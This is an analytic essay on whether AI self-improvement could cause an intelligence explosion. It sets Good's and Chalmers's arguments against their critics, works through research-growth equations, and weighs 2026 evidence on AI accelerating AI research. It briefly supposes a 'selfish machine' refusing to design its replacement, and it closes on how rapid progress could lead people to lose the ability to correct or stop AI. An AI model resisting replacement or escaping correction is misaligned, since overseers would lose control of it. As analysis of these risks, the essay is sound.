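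Good thought this might end in a Utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. He also expected little warning, because he guessed that a mechanical brain would not be much use until it approached a "critical size". If so, the world would go quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many. He therefore favoured experiments with AI on ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. OpenAI defended the gradual release of its models on similar grounds in February 2023.

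Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he described the mechanism. Engineers would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a gifted baby, educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He used "explosive" to mean far faster than any science had ever advanced, and guessed it would happen in 1978. He also thought the plan might fail. Machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely, and a very large brain might be impossible to organise. A selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement, in which case people could let it enlarge itself instead.

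*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) contains the famous version of the argument. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

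Writers who quote the passage usually drop the condition, according to an article on the technology site Gizmodo. Good's condition is also strange, because people would have to trust the machine's own advice about how to control it. In the full passage, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reprints, he adds that people seldom made this point outside science fiction. Even so, he began the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building the machine early.

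### Chalmers's premises

Good's argument takes up three sentences. The philosopher David Chalmers divided it into premises in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), so that an opponent would have to say which one was false. In his terms, AI is a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++ is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises and conclusion are:

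1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each line also includes the words "absent defeaters". A defeater is something that stops people or machines from using an ability they have, such as a lack of interest, a deliberate ban or a disaster like a war that destroyed the world's chip factories. A discovery that smarter machines are no better at designing machines would not be a defeater, because it would show that the argument was wrong.

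Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who can plan ahead should be able to do it faster. He admits that evolution may have needed extraordinary luck, or a history too complicated to repeat, but does not think this is likely. In 2010 he thought human-level AI would more likely than not arrive by 2100, but he would have been surprised to see it within thirty years.

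The second premise depends on how people create AI. Some methods of producing intelligence can't be improved to produce greater intelligence. Sexual reproduction produces human-level minds, but getting better at it doesn't make the children more intelligent. A perfect computer copy of a human brain would be no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is different, since developers can usually improve the learning procedure or continue the training. One objection is that human intelligence might be at or near a maximum. Chalmers replies that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to hit the limit.

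The third premise contains Good's reasoning. If people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, it can design something better than the best machine they can design. Since people designed this machine, it can design something better than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor.

This produces an endless series of better machines, but it doesn't yet produce an explosion, because the steps might get smaller and smaller.

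### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers fills the gap with a "proportionality thesis", the claim that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If a 10% gain in one generation brings a 10% gain in the next, and so on, the 49th generation is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the system that began the series. Good's reasoning is equally sound if the gains keep halving, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. Every generation is still better than the last, but the series levels off about 21% above where it began.

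The thesis only has to hold for one type of machine that people can build, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++. Commentators on the paper said little about the thesis, which mildly disappointed Chalmers.

Even a steady 10% gain per generation doesn't determine how quickly the gains would come. If each generation took ten years to build, 49 of them would take almost five centuries. To get "soon after", Chalmers also assumes that AI+ will run on much faster hardware than the brain. In the extreme version, each machine designs a successor that is twice as fast. If the first generation takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and infinitely many fit into four years. The laws of physics would stop this at some point, though perhaps only far above human level.

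The result also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Four machines that score 1, 2, 4 and 8 on one test would score 0, 1, 2 and 3 on another that reported the base-2 logarithm of the same ability. Their progress looks like an explosion on the first test and steady improvement on the second. Chalmers responds by allowing only measures that roughly match people's intuitive sense of intelligence, which is reasonable but not very precise.

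He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious technical obstacle. But he expects that if anything prevents an explosion, it will be a choice. People might decide not to build such machines, or the machines might decline to build their successors, as Good's selfish machine would.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

François Chollet, who created the neural network software library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that there is no general intelligence to increase. If he is right, a thesis about percentage gains in intelligence makes little sense. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance when its results are averaged over all possible problems. In his view, octopuses and people are each good at living as their own species, and a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days.

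Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that the theorem gives equal weight to worlds in which the past is no guide to the future. The actual world is not like that, he argued, and in it some methods work for more problems than others. He gave the example of predicting coin tosses. A program that always gives heads a probability of 0.73 is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias. Laplace's rule, which after *M* heads and *N* tails gives heads a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2), soon does about as well on that coin and can also learn any other bias. But if the coin simply alternates between heads and tails, the rule stays near one half, while a person spots the pattern and predicts every toss. None of the three is perfectly general, but each can handle more kinds of coin than the one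 before.

This deals with the theorem, but ranking systems from less to more general doesn't define what a 10% difference would be. Chalmers had a better answer. He restated the argument without intelligence, so that it needs only some ability that lets systems with more of it build systems with more still, and a link between that ability and the ones people care about. Programming might be such an ability. Chalmers says it is an open question whether skill in science, persuasion or war would then rise along with it. A model could become very good at writing training code while its political judgement hardly improved.

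### One mind against the rest of the world

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, finds it plausible that machines will eventually be better than people at nearly every mental task. But he rejects the idea of a "local explosion", in which one project with a tiny share of the world's resources overtakes everyone else within weeks. He and Yudkowsky argued about this on a blog in 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts.

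Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, whose tools can be used to improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until it is productive enough to expand suddenly and dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few people have had such a head start in such an important technology, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

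Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak, since what the team produced did not feed back strongly enough into the team.

Hanson returned to the subject in 2014 on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He argued that "intelligence" is a name for being good at many tasks, which depends on many separate mental modules, so "there's no one place to improve it". He compared the idea of one project inventing superintelligence to someone in the year 1000 imagining that a blacksmith could forge an industry. He also asked why feedback should favour a single project, since if better software makes it easier to write better software, it does so for everyone.

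The first half of this argument now looks weak, because developers of large language models do have something like one place to improve. Scaling up a single training procedure improved GPT-3 at many tasks at once. The second half is stronger, since rival AI companies buy similar chips, read the same papers and hire one another's staff, which makes it hard for any of them to keep an advance to itself. But this concerns who would be involved in an explosion, and Chalmers's premises could still be true if the whole industry accelerated together.

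### Whether good ideas get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad challenges the proportionality thesis most directly. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but it disputes how fast intelligence would grow after that. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The first fish are near the surface and easy to fool, and each later one takes longer to catch.

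Thorstad cites drug research, where a billion dollars, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. In semiconductors, research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. He argues that smarter researchers would face the same difficulty, because easy discoveries become scarce no matter who does the research.

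Chips kept improving through that eighteen-fold fall in productivity, however, because companies put far more people and money into the work. Lower productivity slows progress only if effort doesn't grow fast enough to compensate. Human effort is hard to multiply indefinitely, but if AI systems did the research, each advance might supply more and better researchers. The outcome would then depend on whether research effort grew faster than productivity fell. Thorstad notes that some models that predict an explosion already include falling productivity.

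He also argues that huge increases in computing power have brought only modest gains in ability. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in compute has produced only linear growth in playing strength, as measured by Elo ratings. But the Elo scale is logarithmic. Each 400-point rise in a player's rating multiplies their expected ratio of points won to points lost against the same opponent by ten. Measured by that ratio, the linear growth becomes exponential, so the choice of scale is as much of a problem for the sceptics as for Chalmers.

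Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers's evidence is stronger. To support the proportionality thesis, Chalmers observes that the difference in ability between Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of a field, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer. Both criticisms are fair, and they leave the thesis with little direct support.

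They do not show that it is false over a short range. Thorstad himself says that falling productivity may not be a severe threat to research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. His case is strongest against the claim that machines will become thousands of times as intelligent as people. Ten years of progress in one year would fall well short of that, but might still be too fast for governments to keep up with.

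### Returns on reinvested thinking

Yudkowsky had already treated Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow as an open question. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats the return an AI system would get from investing its thinking in getting better at thinking as the important quantity. The system might obtain more processors, design faster ones or find better algorithms, and each would give it more thinking to invest.

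Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Its behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. A reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. Fermi's reactor reached 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until he shut it down 28 minutes later. It was that slow only because a small fraction of the neutrons appeared after a delay. Had *k* been 1.0006 without counting those neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a chain reaction thus depends on how long each round takes as well as on *k*. Yudkowsky says he does not mean this as an argument by analogy, and one difference is that Fermi had calculated in advance when his reactor would become critical, whereas nobody can calculate the equivalent point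 for AI.

The paper describes three possible outcomes. In a "fizzle", the returns are logarithmic. With a million units of work, an AI system might raise its ability by 6 units (the base-10 logarithm of a million), and reinvesting those 6 would raise the total gain to only 6.000003. Millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would then achieve little more than one copy would. In a "combustion", AI gradually speeds up the growth of the world economy, which is roughly Hanson's view. In an "explosion", an AI system quickly improves its own software or acquires more hardware, without waiting for new chip factories.

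Yudkowsky defends the third outcome by arguing that people reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers but could not use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI system could do the equivalent. He adds that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improvements in intelligence did not become drastically harder. He calls this version of the point "incredibly oversimplified". The evolutionary record is some evidence against a fizzle just below the human level. It is weaker evidence about what happens above that level, or about engineering, since a change that natural selection finds easily may be hard for a designer, and vice versa.

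The first point is the stronger reply to Thorstad, who wrote later. The figures for drugs and chips come from researchers whose brains stayed the same throughout, so they cannot show what happens when the researchers improve too, though they do show how much improvement it would take to keep up.

### A thousand copies of one researcher

Chollet also claimed that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers who think a thousand times faster and have access to computers but not to new physics or biology experiments. He guessed that progress might be fifty times faster. He also guessed that giving today's researchers processors a thousand times as fast would speed up progress by a factor of five at most.

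Suppose a laboratory's best researcher is an AI system, and the laboratory makes a thousand copies of it but still has the same 10,000 processors for experiments. Some work speeds up immediately. The copies can read every relevant paper in a day, write and check code, analyse old results and pursue hundreds of ideas in parallel.

Adding researchers doesn't shorten a large training run. The biggest Llama 2 model would need about a week on 10,000 processors like Meta's. The laboratory can do about fifty such runs a year, but now has a thousand researchers who each want one. The copies also think no faster than the original, so extra copies don't help much with an idea that needs ten steps of reasoning, each building on the last.

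If a project used to take a hundred days, sixty for thinking and programming and forty for waiting for runs, it would still take forty days even if a thousand copies divided the thinking and programming perfectly. The laboratory would be two and a half times as fast. Yudkowsky's factor of fifty would require waiting to have taken only about two of the original hundred days. He anticipated part of this problem and expected researchers to switch to smaller experiments that finish sooner, which works when their results reliably predict those of large experiments.

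The sharing would not be perfect either. All the copies start with the same training, hunches and blind spots, so the thousandth adds less than the second. Garry Kasparov once beat thousands of chess players who coordinated their moves online under the guidance of four masters, which Yudkowsky blames on the slowness of human speech. AI systems could communicate much faster, as Good pointed out in 1962, but that would not help with an idea that none of them was likely to have.

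Up to this point the gain happens only once, as with Yudkowsky's man with a single bond. It compounds only if the copies discover how to make a better researcher, or how to train one with less compute, and the laboratory then copies the improved researcher. OpenAI was running a mild version of this experiment in 2026, but its count of agents' workdays measures how much the agents worked, not whether the gains compounded.

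### What logic settles and what needs measuring

Good's core inference is logically valid. If every machine can and does design a better machine than its own designer could, the machines keep getting better. If each gain is also a fixed percentage, enough generations will lead to AI++. Hanson and Thorstad do not dispute either step. Both are also willing to accept, or at least grant, the first two premises, which are forecasts.

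The proportionality thesis, by contrast, depends on three things that researchers would have to measure: how much a better model speeds up research on its successor, how long that research takes, and for how many generations the gain lasts. The 2026 white paper's estimates of *r*, the returns to research effort, bear on the first, but they concern the efficiency of AI software, not intelligence. Nobody can measure later generations before they exist. A forecast of a few very fast years can rest on the next one or two generations, but a forecast of machines as far beyond people as people are beyond mice has to extrapolate through all of them.

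## What decides whether progress speeds up or slows down

Good and Chalmers left open whether each gain in AI would come sooner than the one before. Economists have an equation for this kind of question, called a semi-endogenous growth model, which they use to study how research raises productivity. For AI, let *A* be software efficiency, the amount of useful work that AI software gets out of a given amount of compute. If *A* doubles, a company can run twice as many copies of a model on the same chips. Let *E* be research effort. Then

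growth rate of *A* = *k* × *E*^λ × *A*^(−β).

The constant *k* sets the starting speed. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well extra effort adds up. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress. If it is 0.5, doubling the rate takes four times the effort, because researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for one another. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Thorstad's pond, where fish become ever scarcer, corresponds to a β above zero. If β is 0.5 and effort stays the same, the rate of progress halves each time efficiency quadruples.

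With human researchers, *E* depends on hiring. If effort grows steadily, efficiency can too, but only when the two changes on the right-hand side cancel out, which happens when *A* grows λ/β times as fast as *E*. The ratio λ/β is *r*, the returns to research effort. When *r* is 2, efficiency doubles twice each time effort doubles. If a company stopped hiring, its progress would slow down for any β above zero.

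Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling of efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(λ − β). Each doubling then takes less time than the last if λ is larger than β (*r* above 1), more time if λ is smaller (*r* below 1), and the same time if they are equal (*r* exactly 1).

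### Three worked cases

In this model, each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first takes six months.

| λ | β | *r* | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Tenth doubling takes | First ten doublings take | All doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.71 | 8 days | 20 months | About 20 months |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 | 3.2 months | 45 months | About 90 months |
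| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 1.07 | 11 months | 84 months | No limit |

With an *r* of 2, the doublings take 6 months, 4.2 months, 3 months and so on. This infinite series adds up to 6 / (1 − 0.71), or about 20 months, at which point the equation gives infinite efficiency. That is physically impossible, and the equation allows it because it leaves out the minimum amount of computation that any task requires.

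An *r* of 1.2 also leads to infinity, but without a sudden jump on the way. The second doubling arrives only twelve days sooner than it would at a steady pace. After nearly four years, software is a thousand times as efficient, and progress is only twice as fast as at the start. Someone watching the first year or two could easily mistake this for steady growth.

Progress with an *r* of 0.83 slows down, but it still produces a thousandfold gain in seven years. The starting speed can matter more than *r*. If full automation immediately made research ten times as fast, the first doubling would take 18 days and ten doublings would take a little over eight months, even though each would be slower than the last.

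The value of *r* also doesn't determine how fast progress happens. With a λ of 0.5 and a β of 0.25, *r* is still 2, but the endless series takes about 38 months instead of 20.

A forecast therefore needs several numbers. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate *r* as well as the initial speed-up from automation, the distance to the limits of software, and how much is lost when many researchers work in parallel. They guessed at about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. Those odds depend on the estimates, and the estimates of *r* are not very good.

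### How much is known about *r*

Davidson had published an earlier model in 2023, while working at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. Davidson measured the distance in "effective compute", which combines the amount of compute with the quality of the algorithms, so doubling the algorithms' efficiency counts the same as doubling the compute. He estimated how much more effective compute AI would need to automate all the tasks than to automate 20% of them, and how fast companies would acquire it.

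*Davidson on takeoff speeds* (2023), an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives Davidson's answer as about three years, with significantly superhuman AI less than a year later. The article compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope has no sudden breaks but is still deadly. Davidson's model includes partial automation, better hardware and rising spending on chips, so the three-year figure does not measure what software research could do on its own.

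Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), asked the broader question of whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast. They found this plausible if AI could replace human labour in general, because companies can produce more AI workers much faster than a population can grow. They did not think high confidence was justified, and they left questions about regulation and physical bottlenecks, among others, unsettled. AI software could improve very quickly without the economy growing ten times as fast, since houses and power stations take time to build. Their caution is therefore only indirect evidence about *r* for software.

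Daniel Eth and Davidson took up that narrower question in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They argued that the returns to software research could be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI had fully automated the work. But *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* acknowledges that both it and Eth and Davidson's paper draw heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and others published in 2024, so neither paper independently confirms the other.

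The 2026 white paper's central estimates of *r* range from about 1.2 to 1.9, which covers most of the gap between the second and first rows of the table. Lowering an *r* of 1.2 by only a sixth would bring it to 1, where the acceleration disappears.

Historical data can't easily provide that kind of precision. Nobody records "research effort" directly, so economists estimate it from headcounts, salaries or spending. The number of researchers and the compute for their experiments also grew over the same years, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed.

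Suppose that doubling both the number of researchers and the amount of compute made efficiency double 1.2 times. If people and compute contributed equally, doubling the people alone would produce only 0.6 doublings. An *r* of 1.9, the top of the white paper's range, would likewise fall to 0.95. On this reading, adding AI researchers to a fixed stock of chips would not cause an explosion anywhere in that range.

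The usual reply is that if an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, researchers can run twice as many experiments of the same quality on the same chips, so both inputs rise together and *r* keeps its original value. This is a good reply if experiments of the same quality are enough, but it is weaker if each new generation of models has to be studied at a larger scale than the last.

Hardware need not stay fixed forever either. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a self-described rough note by Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, improves chip technology or helps to produce more chips. If the stock of compute doubled every time software efficiency doubled, research effort would quadruple, and in the third row of the table each doubling would take 0.76 times as long as the last instead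 of 1.07 times. Progress could therefore still accelerate with an *r* below 1 for software alone, but this would depend on factories, which take years to build and are easier for governments to see.

### Compute, waiting and unautomated work

The tasks that AI can't yet do limit how much it can speed up research, as waiting for runs did in the laboratory with a thousand copies. The equation leaves out this limit, which engineers call Amdahl's law, because it treats research as a single activity that AI either does or doesn't do. If a project takes 100 hours and AI does 90 of them ten times as fast, those 90 hours become 9 and the other 10 stay the same. The project then takes 19 hours, which is about 5.3 times as fast overall.

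The same arithmetic makes the last few tasks unusually valuable to automate. Automating 99% of the work instead of 90%, at the same tenfold speed, would raise the overall gain from 5.3 times to 9.2 times. A laboratory could therefore see modest effects for years and large ones soon after. It could also stall if the last few tasks proved hard to automate, and knowing the share of work already automated would not be enough to predict which would happen.

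Training runs also limit how much progress can speed up, because researchers have to wait for a new model to finish training. Suppose that *r* is 2 but no doubling can take less than three months. The first three doublings take 6, 4.2 and 3 months, and every later one takes 3, so progress stops accelerating. Efficiency no longer becomes infinite in a finite time, but it still grows sixteenfold each year, compared with fourfold at the starting pace. The delay applies only to gains that need a new model. A better scaffold or a more efficient way to run an existing model takes effect immediately.

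Compute for experiments is the most disputed limit. Let *L* be research labour and *C* be compute, with both equal to 1 today. A common way to combine them is

*E* = [½ *L*^ρ + ½ *C*^ρ]^(1/ρ).

The exponent ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. If a company gained unlimited AI researchers but no new chips, effort could never exceed twice today's level with ρ at −1, or 32 times today's level with ρ at −0.2. As ρ approaches zero, the ceiling disappears, and quadrupling labour doubles effort. With a ceiling and fixed compute for experiments, the feedback eventually fails, because effort stops rising with efficiency while ideas keep getting harder to find.

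Davidson argued in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that a low ceiling was unlikely, because researchers with little compute can run smaller experiments, choose them more carefully or design them to use less compute. He also doubted that estimates of ρ from ordinary industries would apply to a sudden abundance of AI researchers, since nobody has observed anything like it.

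In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate whether labour can replace compute in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model it could, which would allow software to take off on fixed hardware. They got the opposite result when they adjusted compute for the growing size of the best AI models, on the assumption that useful experiments have to keep up with that size. Progress then required both labour and compute, and adding researchers without more chips would soon achieve little.

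The disagreement is therefore about whether small experiments reliably predict what happens in large models. Eleven years of data from four companies can't settle this statistically, and laboratories that know more from their own experiments have a commercial reason to keep the results private. An AI system might also become better than people at learning from small experiments, in which case a figure from before 2025 would be too pessimistic.

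### What the data of 2026 show about the pace

By 2026 AI's growing role in research could be measured, but reactions to it still differed widely. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Helen Toner, Kendrea Beers and colleagues on a workshop organised with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that some observers saw evidence that full automation was coming and might lead to rapid acceleration, while others saw a mundane extension of existing software tools.

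Part of the difficulty is that companies can count many things that are not progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts its measurements into inputs (such as how much its researchers use agents), the research process, and outputs. The outputs include lines of code, numbers of experiments, and an index of what the resulting models can do. Only the index comes close to *A*, and a company could double its experiments without learning twice as much.

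Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated what this might mean for a researcher's total output. He assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before and that AI had not made code wordier. Under those assumptions, coding agents alone more than doubled that output in every economic model he tried.

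In a simple model of the reasoning, research output is the square root of code times other work. Eight times as much code, with other work unchanged, would give √8, or about 2.8, times the output. The figure is lower if AI-written code is longer for the same job. Not all of Kwa's colleagues at METR agreed with his assumptions. A researcher's higher output also doesn't bring the next model forward by the same factor.

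Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), a safety report on one of its models, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code. The new model scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and investment.

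A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In that article, the phrase means AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug the next ones, a much looser meaning than Anthropic's.

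Both statements could be true. In the growth equation, a laboratory has to keep adding effort to maintain its pace, and AI may have supplied some of the effort Google added. If so, progress would have slowed without AI, but the index would still show no acceleration. Google's report is still the better evidence on whether the pace rose, because it rests on a measured trend. An interview about faster releases does not show that each release improved by as much as before.

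Outside researchers had already found an acceleration across the industry, but with a different likely cause. Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, examined four measures of ability in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). These included the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on a common scale, and measures of mathematical ability and the length of task a model can complete. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and tested how well they predicted the next six months. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, as in the first two rows of the table.

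Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Across those three, two straight lines predicted progress best, one for reasoning models and one for other models, and the first was roughly two to three times as steep. This suggests a change in technique around 2024, when companies began to train reasoning models and give them more compute for each answer. People can invent such techniques without help from AI. But several accelerating curves predicted progress on individual measures nearly as well, so the data don't rule out a feedback loop.

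The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML tasks, showed no acceleration. These tasks give a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggested that companies had not trained their models for such conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. They are therefore limited evidence about AI in general, although programming is a large part of AI research.

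### Anthropic's doubled pace

The strongest evidence that AI has accelerated its own development comes from Anthropic. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same report was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

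METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and examining internal data. News coverage, such as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), said the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. But METR was describing well-specified tasks and comparing the current pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

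The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less specialised for benchmarks than its rivals' are.

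Much also depends on models that the public can't use. They make it much harder to argue that the rate of progress has stayed the same apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at released models could reach that conclusion. The speed-up surprised some well-informed people, including Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

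METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration in late 2025, though it called this judgement substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Reasoning models are also an unlikely cause, since the first appeared in 2024, inside METR's baseline period. But METR thought that factors other than AI had probably influenced the speed-up, and with only a year of data, it is hard to distinguish AI's contribution from the effect of a change in management or one unusually good idea.

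Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model research and development in September. If that work had previously taken 26% of the working time and Claude did it instantly, Amdahl's law implies that the whole would be roughly 1.35 times as fast. To nearly double the pace, AI would also have had to greatly speed up the work that people still led. That is plausible, because engineers use coding agents throughout the day, but the 26% figure does not establish it.

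Readers can't check the central judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the items removed. These are close to the quantities an outsider would need to estimate *r*.

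Even a doubling of the pace of progress does not show that *r* is above 1. In the growth equation with a λ of 0.6, raising effort once to 3.2 times its old level would double the pace. If effort then stayed there and β was 0.5, progress would return to its old speed after efficiency doubled twice more. An explosion requires the pace to keep rising as models improve, without ever-larger additions of people and chips from outside. Mowshowitz reads METR's report as finding no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns so far, but he regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

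METR's figures have nonetheless changed some forecasts substantially. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. Their group, the AI Futures Project, is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid automation, and they found that the real speed-up was five months ahead of the one in the scenario. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Before METR's report, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, had given even odds that this would happen before 2029.

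That is a large revision to base on about a year of data from one company, especially when Google's index had stayed on its trend. The forecast could still be right, because Anthropic may have automated more of its research than Google had. If so, Google's index should rise faster as its automation catches up, and Anthropic's should keep accelerating after the easiest tasks are done.

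## Why rapid self-improvement could be hard to control

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace an AI system. A company whose models improved ten times as fast as before might still be in full control of them, because it could test each new model and fix its faults more often. The warnings that Hinton and Bengio gave in 2023 therefore need a further reason why rapid improvement would lead to loss of control. Researchers have suggested five, and someone who rejects one of them can still accept the others.

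### Too little time to prepare

OpenAI warned in its 2023 Preparedness Framework that a burst of gains "could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react", a line quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. This argument assumes that dangerous abilities could arrive in weeks, while testing a model, fixing the weaknesses found and passing laws all take months, however fast AI advances.

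Suppose a major advance comes once a year and preparing defences against it takes three months. The defences are then ready nine months before the next advance. If progress became ten times as fast, a comparable advance would arrive about every five weeks, and two more would come before the defences against the first were ready. If the same people had to prepare for one advance at a time, they could prepare for only four of the ten advances each year.

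Computer security has already faced a small version of this problem. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks, and that the hard part was now patching them fast enough. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, considers a scenario in which jumps in capability of that size come every week or even every day.

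But attackers need time too. Someone with a design for a dangerous virus still has to obtain materials and grow it, so physical delays slow down the weapon as well as the vaccine. This objection is good where people have to build something, but weaker for software, because a model that finds a flaw can exploit it at once, while thousands of organisations have to install the patch.

Lack of time matters for control mainly because it weakens the other safeguards. A disaster that nobody had time to prevent would not by itself be a loss of control, because people might still be able to stop the system that caused it. Davidson told Transformer that it is most important to go slowly when the most extreme risks are emerging.

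### People review less of the work

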